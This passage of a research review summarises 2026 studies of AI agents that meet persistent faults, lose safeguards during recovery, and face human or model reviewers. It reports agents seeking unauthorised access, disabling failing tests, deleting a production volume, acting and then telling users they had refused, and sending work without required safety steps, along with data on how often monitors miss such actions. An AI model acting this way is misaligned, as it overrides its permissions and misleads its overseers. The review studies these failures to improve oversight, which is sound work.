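Both the best model and GPT-4o, which completed only 36% of the tasks, often called the same tool again. A repeated call may succeed after a timeout but not after a field has been renamed, so an agent needs to distinguish between the two.

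Tian and colleagues tested whether agents lacked time or information by letting five models retry the tasks they had failed, out of a set of 200. Ten extra rounds of work raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. A short hint about the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points, which offset most of the harm from the faults. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, reached a success rate of 52% with extra rounds and 84% with hints.

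Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck, because the models could usually recover once they knew what was wrong. The size of the gap supports this, although a hint about a fault may also suggest the remedy. In 49% of failed runs, the agent kept calling tools without recovering. In another 27%, it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. Because every task was solvable, these tests can't show whether an agent would recognise an unsolvable one.

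### Continuing after the evidence is clear

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent cannot finish a task without help. The test, ImpasseBench, starts with 102 repair tasks from ten Python software projects. The researchers added one of twelve faults to the agent's working environment and left the task unchanged.

| Type of fault | Number | Example | Appropriate response |
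|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | 6 | The agent cannot write to the file it has to repair | Try the permitted remedies, then report that the task needs outside help |
| Limit on testing | 3 | The agent cannot read the test files | Save the repair and report that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | 2 | A command fails once | Retry |
| Mismatch | 1 | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report this |

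Eight models made 19,371 runs in total, including some with no fault, for comparison. Each run had a limit of 80 steps, which was enough for ordinary work, since 98.5% of the runs with no fault or a temporary one finished within it.

Some effort after an error is reasonable, so the researchers needed to identify when it stopped being useful. For each persistent barrier, they defined what evidence would show that the agent needed outside help. A program then found the step at which each run had gathered that evidence. If the disk is read-only, one explicit error message is enough. If a software package is missing, the agent must also have tried to install or download it and failed. If the sandbox stops responding, the rule requires three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault produces the same error twice and then clears.

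In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder owned by the system administrator. By step 5, the agent had been denied the edit, had checked who owned the folder, and had failed to change the permissions. Only a person with more access could help, but the agent kept trying to write to the folder, sought administrator access, and disabled the failing test before it ran out of steps.

In 98.6% of all runs with persistent barriers, the agents gathered sufficient evidence, taking a mean of 7.5 steps. They then made another 38.9 calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used the whole budget. Only 20.3% of runs ended within ten steps of the agents having the evidence. The agents could have finished honestly by ending the task and marking the result as unverified.

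These averages combine very different models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two versions of an OpenAI model, never used up the budget and made about 10 or 11 calls after the evidence was sufficient. Kimi K2.5 used up the budget in most of its runs. Saving work or confirming a suspicion may justify a few extra calls, but hardly an average of nearly 39.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a gap between evidence and action, while Tian and colleagues found a problem with diagnosis. The findings differ partly because the faults were different. An agent can read the cause in an error such as "read-only file system", but it has to infer that a tool has lost part of a request. ImpasseBench also used a program to decide when the evidence was sufficient. A model could have all the relevant error messages in its history without having drawn the right conclusion from them, so some of the persistence may still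 be a failure of diagnosis.

### Problems discovered midway

Agents also have trouble stopping when they face a conflict or a risk that emerges during the work. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, and the agent should complete one but refuse the other or ask a question about it. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

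In 97 of the pairs, the agent could discover the reason to stop only by using its tools.

| Reason to stop | Pairs handled correctly, average of all models |
|---|---|
| A tool that the task depends on fails | 56% |
| Two sources of evidence conflict | 28% |
| A risk emerges during the work | 55% |

In one task, an agent had to write a briefing from an approved policy document. The file's data listed the approved version as 2024, while the official register listed 2025. The agent should have reported the conflict, but some models wrote the briefing anyway.

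When agents failed to stop in these three kinds of case, they had already seen the reason to stop in a tool's reply 74% of the time. Better checking might have prevented the other quarter or so of the failures. The ImpasseBench result was similar, even though the tasks here range well beyond software repair.

Under the review rule for the valve, a system should become more cautious as the possible harm, L, increases. Liu and colleagues compared tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, with tasks that only require a report. When the agent should have stopped, the models refused 63.0% of the time for changes and 62.0% for reports, so they showed no sign of extra caution about actions that might be hard to undo.

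Some agents acted first and discovered the problem afterwards. Seven models cancelled a flight, leaving the traveller without one, before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have stopped, it took the action or produced the report and then told the user it had refused. In 17.8%, it held back but didn't tell the user, who would have had no reason to step in.

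### Unsafe requests

Persistence can lead agents to exceed their authority. ImpasseBench counted a request as unsafe if the agent sought access nobody had given it or interfered with the tests it was supposed to pass. Without a tool for asking a person, Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one unsafe request in 18.0% of runs with persistent barriers. The next highest rate was 4.2%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

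Every unsafe request that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it needed help. Most of the work also came after that point, with 7.5 steps before it and 38.9 calls after it, so about 84% of unsafe requests would have come after it even if agents made them at random. But none came earlier, so agents probably turned to unsafe requests once ordinary methods had failed.

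The count includes requests that the system refused, so it doesn't measure actual damage. It also covers only a few kinds of behaviour. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent with no detected violations may still be unsafe.

### Losing a safeguard during recovery

Sometimes the failed step is a safety measure. An agent might have to back up a file before changing it, scan a document before sending it to another company, or check access rights before querying a database. If the scan fails, the agent can wait, use another scanner or report the problem. It can also send the document unscanned, which completes the task as the user described it.

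*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave after an action fails, using seven models and twelve types of task. When the researchers made a protective step fail, agents went on to act without that protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when faults were introduced at random. The agents still completed the task in 39 of those 50 runs, which a test that measured only completion would have counted as successes.

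Failures account for only part of the problem, because agents also acted without the required protection in 84 of the 251 runs that had no faults (33.5%). The overall rate was 37.2% with random faults and 49.4% with faults targeted at the protective step. Random and targeted runs encountered faults at different rates, which partly explains the contrast between 9 and 41.

Qwen Plus lost protection much more often when the protective step failed, while GPT-4.1 mini ignored the safeguard from the start in 25 of its 36 runs where that step failed. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36.

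Clearer error messages did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, with four models, Ma and colleagues varied how the software described the failed protection. Agents then lost protection in 43 of 143 runs with an explicit failure message, and in 48 of 142 runs with a message that the status was unknown. In 68 runs, an agent planned to continue even after a trustworthy check showed that the protection was missing. Pakhomov and colleagues likewise found that warning a model about a wrong record made no detectable difference unless the warning included the correct value.

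### Attaching safety conditions to effects

Ma and colleagues' remedy is a system called ARGUS, which attaches each safety condition to an effect, meaning a change that an action makes outside the agent. For example, the condition "no document leaves the company unscanned" would apply to sending documents, so it would still hold whichever tool the agent used. If the condition were only a step in a plan, the agent could lose it when the plan changed.

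The system works as follows:

1. People define in advance which conditions each sensitive effect must meet.
2. The system records evidence that a condition holds, and ties it to a specific item. A scan counts only for the version of the document that was scanned and the destination the agent gave.
3. When a protective step fails, the condition remains, and so does any valid evidence for other conditions.
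4. The agent can look for another way to meet the condition and, if it wants, test a new plan on copies first.
5. Just before each effect, the system checks the conditions again. If one no longer holds, it blocks the action and reports what is missing.

The last check catches evidence or approval that has lapsed since the agent made its plan, for instance because someone edited the document after the scan. In one payment test, a fee rose from 20 to 21 after approval. The new fee was within the permitted limit, but the approval was for a payment with the old fee, so the system required a new approval.

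In 864 runs with four models, protection was lost 97 times, but never in the 576 runs with the safeguards. A correctly built gate should prevent these losses, so it is more informative to look at whether agents could still finish their work. The table shows how many did so, with protection intact, when protective services failed.

| Set-up | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Block unsafe actions only | 9 of 35 | 28 of 36 |
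| Block them and explain how to meet the conditions | 21 of 33 | 35 of 35 |

Guidance made the safeguards much more practical for these two models. It helped Qwen Plus less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro almost always finished without it.

A separate test compared two versions of ARGUS when permission changed after planning. The original version treated permission as lasting for the whole session and allowed all 112 actions whose permission was no longer in force. The other version checked permission just before each action took effect and rejected all 112. These tests used scripted actions instead of letting a model choose them, so they show that the check works but not how agents behave with it in place.

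ARGUS protects only the actions that pass through it, and someone has to write the conditions correctly. For PocketOS, a suitable condition might have barred agents from deleting a volume without current evidence that production did not use it. Nobody would have needed to foresee that an agent might try to fix a credential error with a deletion in order to write that condition.

### Giving an agent a way to ask for help

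Chen and colleagues tested a simpler change to ImpasseBench. They reran every task with an extra tool for asking a person for help, and told the agents to use it for persistent problems they couldn't fix themselves. Using the tool ended the run and filed a short ticket describing the fault and the help the agent needed.

| Runs with persistent barriers | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
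| Gathered sufficient evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Mean step at which they had it | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Mean number of calls after that | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended within ten steps of having it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Used up the 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made an unsafe request after having it | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents gathered the evidence just as early in both cases, so the change mainly affected how they used it. Agents received the tool and the instruction together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 24 of the 29 runs that still included an unsafe request.

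The tool also caused some agents to give up too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, an agent asked for help without repairing anything, although the sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls. The task failed in all ten runs.

Ten runs are only 0.6% of those with temporary faults, while the share of runs that exhausted their budget under persistent barriers fell by 27 percentage points. At those rates, temporary faults would have to be about 45 times as common as persistent barriers before the premature requests the tool caused outnumbered the exhausted budgets it prevented.

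The balance is different for GPT-5.6 Terra, which made nine of the ten premature requests. It had never used up the budget, so it benefited mainly by making about nine fewer calls after the evidence was sufficient. Its success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, or 13 fewer repairs out of 204. The premature requests explain at most nine of those lost repairs, and some of the drop may be chance. An operator using Terra might therefore want software to enforce one or two retries before the agent can ask for help.

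Another model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, used the tool to file a ticket in only 19.7% of its runs with persistent barriers. Otherwise, it usually marked its work as unverified and finished. Chen and colleagues gave this model a monitor, a program that checked for telling combinations of errors. When the monitor found one, it reminded the agent to review what it could still do and offered a partly completed ticket, but left the agent free to continue.

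They tested the monitor on 102 different repair tasks. If the agent asked for help, a script removed the fault and let the agent resume.

| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for help (persistent barriers) | 16.3% | 42.5% |
| Completed the repair (persistent barriers) | 7.6% | 21.8% |
| Completed the repair (no fault) | 50.3% | 49.0% |

With or without the monitor, the agent completed roughly one repair for every two requests for help, which is close to its success rate when there is no fault. The monitor therefore seems to have helped by getting the model to ask, without changing how difficult the repairs were. But the agent still failed to ask in more than half of its runs. The result also comes from one fairly small model, and a person would probably take longer than a script to fix the fault.

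### When advice makes recovery worse

An agent might also do better with advice about how to respond to a fault. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested this on an isolated copy of GitLab, a website where programmers store code and track problems. The agents had to read some files, then create a specified issue and report. When an agent tried to finish with steps missing, the software sent it either advice or a neutral message. The advice listed the unfinished steps and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." The neutral message only told the agent to take another turn.

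The main comparison used three older OpenAI models. Advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate from 65.7% to 57.4%. For GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, the differences were too small and too many results were missing to show an effect in either direction.

In 20 cases, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with the advice. All 20 involved a rate limit, which made the service refuse requests for only one or five seconds, but the agent did not try again and reported that it couldn't finish. The final sentence of the advice may have prompted it to stop, although Gupta could not separate its effect from that of the rest of the message.

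He later tested a revised version that gave the agent more information about which actions had taken effect and what to do next. GPT-4o mini had done worse with the earlier advice than with neutral messages. On new tasks, it reached the correct result in 142 of 192 planned runs with neutral messages and at least 161 of 192 with the revised advice.

Newer models had little to gain from advice, but unsuitable advice could still make one do worse. In a similar set of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reached the correct result whenever this was possible, with or without advice, apart from two Sol runs whose outcomes are unknown. But in an earlier experiment, the original kind of advice made Sol fail 17 tasks that it completed with the neutral message, all during bursts of server errors. The advice never made Sol complete a task that it failed with the neutral message.

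Gupta worked alone and chose which experiment to present as the main one after seeing the results, and nobody independently checked the automated scoring by hand. Still, the GPT-4o mini result fits the premature requests in ImpasseBench. An instruction to stop when blocked helps only if the agent can tell a persistent block from one that will clear in a few seconds.

### What agents leave out when they ask for help

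Escalating a failure to a person works only if that person can act on the report. For ImpasseBench, a language model rated 3,149 tickets that agents had filed when they faced persistent barriers. It rated 74.1% of them as sufficient to act on immediately, 25.9% as needing clarification, and none as useless.

Nearly all the tickets described the fault, the help required and how to recognise when work could resume. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as which changes it had saved and whether it had tested them. A person taking over would then have to repeat work or search the agent's history. After an unexpected outcome, the agent's progress is also the part of a record most likely to be wrong, as UndoBench showed with half-finished actions.

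Models that escalated often did not necessarily write good reports. Kimi K2.5 filed a ticket in 82.0% of its runs with persistent barriers, but only 52.7% of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help far less often, yet 86.9% of its tickets were sufficient.

The ratings may be unreliable. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the tickets and gave its own the highest score, although it did not know which model had written each one. It saw only the task and the ticket, so it could not tell whether an agent's account of its progress was true. A ticket could score highly for clearly describing tests that never ran.

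### Does training for completion cause persistence?

Chen and colleagues attribute the extra effort in ImpasseBench to how companies train coding agents. Developers often reward a model when its repair passes the tests, so the model learns to keep trying. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

A simple calculation shows how the incentive could work. Suppose completing a task earns 1 point and stopping correctly on an impossible task earns s points. The agent believes that the task is impossible with probability m, and that if the task is possible, continuing will complete it. Continuing then earns 1 − m on average, and stopping earns m × s. Stopping pays only if

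m > 1 ÷ (1 + s)

| Points for stopping correctly (s) | Stopping pays if the chance that the task is impossible is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never, short of certainty |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |

If a model gets no reward for stopping correctly, almost any remaining chance of success justifies another attempt. Raising that reward, s, makes the model stop earlier but also makes it abandon more tasks it could have completed.

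In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at Amazon to recover from tool failures, including some that made the task impossible. A completed task earned up to 1 point and an incomplete one at most 0.3. The researchers gave no points for stopping correctly, partly to avoid encouraging the model to stop too early. They reduced the reward for completed tasks that took too long, and removed it if the model repeated an identical call four or more times. But if the model could not complete a task, there was no extra penalty for a long search that avoided such repetition. The model had to learn to stop from its instructions and from practice on impossible tasks.

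This shows that the incentive exists in at least one method, but not that it caused the model to persist, because the researchers did not train a second version that earned points for stopping. It also doesn't show how the companies behind the ImpasseBench models trained them.

Training models to complete tasks does not easily explain some of the ImpasseBench results on its own. All eight models can complete software tasks, and their developers probably rewarded them for it, yet two never used up the budget and others usually did. The Qwen coding models tended to finish early and mark their work as unverified. Training may still explain these differences, but if so, its details must matter more than a general emphasis on completion.

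Giving agents a tool for asking a person also cut extra calls by more than half, without any retraining. Some agents may have continued because they did not think their instructions allowed them to hand over an unfinished task. This is compatible with the training explanation, since a model trained mainly to finish tasks might assume it must finish unless told otherwise.

Lack of information probably contributes too. In the Amazon experiment, training raised the small model's success rate with unreliable tools from 20.1% to 26.4%. The untrained model reached 36.9% when given a summary of which faults usually clear, which tools can replace each other and when to stop. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' result for hints, although both experiments measured success on solvable tasks.

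A better test would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, reward only one for stopping correctly, and compare them on ImpasseBench. If the rewarded copy stopped sooner on persistent faults without giving up more often on temporary ones, that would be good evidence for the training explanation.

### From sandboxes to real work

The researchers decided when faults occurred, so their percentages don't estimate how often agents in ordinary use will behave this way. ImpasseBench has six persistent barriers and only two temporary faults. If most faults in a workplace clear by themselves, as they do on power lines, premature requests for help will matter more than they did in the test.

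Deployed agents could do more or less damage than agents in a sandbox. A company may give its agents narrower permissions than a sandbox does, or have a person watch them and interrupt. But a deployed agent's unsafe requests may also succeed. At PocketOS, the agent found a token that let it delete the volume, while ImpasseBench counted an unsafe request even if the system refused it.

Results for newer models are sparse. Of these studies, only Gupta's includes GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and his tasks were small and supplied the exact text the agent had to write. Both models did well when recovery was possible, but that doesn't show how long they would persist when it wasn't. Liu and colleagues found that later Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than earlier ones, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

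These studies support the claim by Railway's engineer that agents often keep going. They do not show that people would stop sooner, because none of them gave the same blocked tasks to human programmers.

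## Does human approval make the next action safer?

A person who takes over a failure from an agent can reassess the risk of the next action, give permission for it, or do both. A developer who clicks "yes" without reading has only given permission. A program can reassess the risk without anyone's permission, for example by reading a flow meter before it drives a valve again.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends different responses depending on what an agent is missing. An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" should ask which Sarah, how much and why. If an agent can't confirm that its last action worked, it should run one limited check and then continue or hand over the task. If its next step would create a commitment or make a high-impact change that nobody has specifically approved, it should state the consequences and ask for permission.

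An agent can't learn what its last action did by getting permission for the next one. If a payment times out, a manager who replies "send it again" hasn't found out whether the first payment went through.

### What a person can add

A person may know something the system doesn't. For instance, a developer may remember that a volume serves production even if no file records it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that assessment has to happen while an agent is working, because nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance and reviews of finished output miss errors. This is a good argument for assessing risk during the work, but it doesn't show that a person has to do it.

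A person can also be independent of the reasoning that failed, because people and language models learn in different ways and so should tend to fail on different problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) does concede that people make the same mistakes as each other, citing an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams of programmers made correlated errors.

Some decisions depend on values as well as facts. For example, whoever is responsible for customers' records should decide whether an hour's delay is worse than a 1% chance of losing them. Naming an approver gives that person a reason to look carefully and gives anyone harmed someone to hold accountable. Holding the approver accountable is fair only if they had enough time and information to decide properly.

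*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested how a person's help affects a robot that is stuck. Two robots had 25 minutes to clear six pieces of trash from a mock home. One picked up each piece and put it in a box on the other, which carried it away. A language model planned their actions. The study compared three arrangements, and the same twelve people took part in each.

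| Arrangement | Mean pieces collected | Easy pieces | Difficult pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots work alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robots can ask for help after a failure | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| A person controls the robots throughout | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Working alone, the first robot would drop an object without noticing and then search for it repeatedly. When it could ask for help, a person took control remotely, moved the object into the box and described what they had done. The model used this description to correct its plan before continuing.

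None of the autonomous runs collected anything, so the help mattered. But the person provided perception and control rather than permission, so this is evidence for escalation, not approval. Hasegawa and colleagues also didn't separate the effect of the help from that of the report. Everyone controlled the robots throughout before trying the version with requests, so practice may have improved the second result. Practice can't explain why the autonomous runs collected nothing, because nobody was operating the robots in them. Help also carried risks, as one operator made the robots collide while moving an arm back to its starting position.

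### How often do reviewers catch a dangerous action?

Claude Code has traditionally asked users to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93% and attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too.

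A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In the valve example, if the catch rate is 13.6% instead of the assumed 80%, the expected saving from a review after the second failure drops from 78.4 to 13.3, which is less than the review's cost of 30.

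Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a separate model to check actions and block dangerous ones. It blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. After a block, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. This limit counts blocked actions rather than failures, so an agent that keeps repeating a harmless but failing command may never reach it.

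These are the developer's own figures for a product it sells. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm anything of their own. Anthropic also reports that in real use, among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

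Reviewers did better in an independent experiment with people who don't work in software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 participants to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

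For another group, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participants. It correctly referred all seven unrequested actions, but the participants approved them 46% of the time. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because a person can authorise something they didn't originally ask for. For example, 84% of this group allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

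A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. Still, the result shows that a rule can offer little protection if it only leads to another prompt.

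A visible failure might make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the available checks, and in others the checks failed visibly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11.

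The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Overall, programmers fixed about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure. Their confidence was a poor predictor of success, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. Time spent was a better predictor, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

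### Why supervisors lose track of the situation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains why people who supervise automation are often badly placed to take over from it. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations. When a fault occurs, the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice.

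An operator who runs a plant by hand also builds a mental picture of its current state. Bainbridge noted that such operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has to act without this picture. A developer who returns to an agent after two hours has the same problem, because they know the task they set but not what the agent has done since.

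Asking the person to keep watching doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Requiring a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. She described monitoring as "very boring but very responsible" work, with no opportunity to maintain the skills it demands.

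Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and said that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If the process could safely wait several minutes, a person could work out what was happening and decide what to do.

Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, makes the problem worse. An approval prompt is a suggestion, because the agent has already chosen the action. More explanation may only make the reviewer more confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes tests of a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

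A careful reviewer may still answer too late, as happened during Waymo's backlog, or misread the situation, as operators in the control room did at Three Mile Island.

### What should an approver see?

Many approval prompts give the reviewer little to assess. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script could contain any command.

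*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better people decide with more information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

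Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They were divided equally among four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
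| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The summary may have added a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with and without the summary.

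Even with a short description, these volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that half of the requests they saw were unsafe and judging them was their only task. The testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones while trying to write code. Ordinary approval is probably more like what the testers did.

Hossain and colleagues recommend that an approval request quote the user's instruction, state the exact action, describe its combined effect and link each claim to evidence. The unsafe requests they studied came from attacks rather than failed actions. After a failure, the reviewer also needs to know the state observed since then, what the system has tried, what remains uncertain, what the next action could damage and whether anyone could undo it.

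For an invented example, suppose an agent copies a museum's photograph catalogue to a backup disk every night. Tonight the copy fails because the disk is full, and the agent wants to make room by deleting a folder. A bare prompt would ask "Delete the folder catalogue_old?" and offer yes or no. The folder's name suggests that nobody needs it, so a tired curator would probably agree. A better request would contain the following:

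| The curator needs to know | What the request states |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | Copy tonight's catalogue to the backup disk. It did not mention deleting anything. |
| Observed state, at 11:40 p.m. | The disk is full. The copy is 61% complete, and the original catalogue is undamaged. |
| Already tried | One retry, which failed with the same error. |
| Still uncertain | Whether copies of 1,900 photographs in catalogue_old exist anywhere else. They are not in the current catalogue. |
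| Possible damage | Permanent loss of those 1,900 photographs. |
| Can anyone undo it? | No. The disk keeps no deleted files. |
| If nobody answers | The agent waits. Last night's backup remains available. |

The curator can now see that waiting would do little harm and deletion could destroy something unique. They might connect another disk, an option that a yes-or-no prompt doesn't offer.

To write this request, the agent had to compare the two collections, which was most of the risk assessment. If it had found a current copy of every old photograph, a preset rule could have let it go ahead with the deletion without asking anyone. Some of the value of asking a person may therefore come from the work the system has to do first.

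The facts need to come from records of what happened, because the agent's own account may repeat its mistake. The account may also leave out part of the agent's progress, as many ImpasseBench tickets did. Hossain and colleagues' display used a separate recorder that captured the agent's actual commands and their effects.

Full requests also take longer to read. At 33.2 seconds each, a hundred a day would take about 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short descriptions. This is practical only if the system asks less often. Users seem to engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, users may reject some plans because they prefer another approach, rather than because they have noticed a danger.

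### Can another program review the action?

Automated review isn't affected by boredom, and it can check every action faster than a person could. Auto mode has blocked some of the fixes that agents attempt after a failure. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. It is also designed to stop an agent from searching for other credentials after an authentication error, a search similar to the one that led the PocketOS agent to its token.

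In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its authority. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

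The check described in that account reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence it. It also doesn't read replies from tools, because they might contain hostile instructions. This is a drawback after a failure, since the check can't see the error message in the tool's reply. Anthropic has since given the check more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a project has unsaved changes that a command could destroy.

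A reviewer that shares the first system's errors adds little protection, and AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. So a stronger reviewer can make fewer errors than a weak one, but its remaining errors can be harder to catch because the first system is more likely to share them.

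Adding more reviewers has limited value for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts k judges with an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine models acting as judges, with a correlation of 0.391, are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

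People and programs can also miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those, compared with the 16 or so expected if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's. Using both would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A different model may still share the first one's assumptions about the task. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI code reviewer also needs an external reference, such as a written specification. Without one, it can compare the code only with other code, not with what the user wanted. For a physical system, the reference could come from separate sensors, such as the sun sensors that Hitomi's fault detection did not use.

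Hossain and colleagues' monitor had a separate record of events and the user's original restrictions. When it could block actions, the number of attack runs in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 52 of 120 to 6, and the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 of 120 to 100. In a separate test of forbidden effects that built up over several steps, the monitor detected 69 of 80 with the user's restrictions and 30 without them.

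The monitor can also return "unknown" when its evidence is incomplete. In the tests it blocked those actions, which did little harm while its records were complete. When the researchers removed some records, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person instead, with the missing evidence stated. The person would receive fewer requests and could concentrate on finding that evidence.
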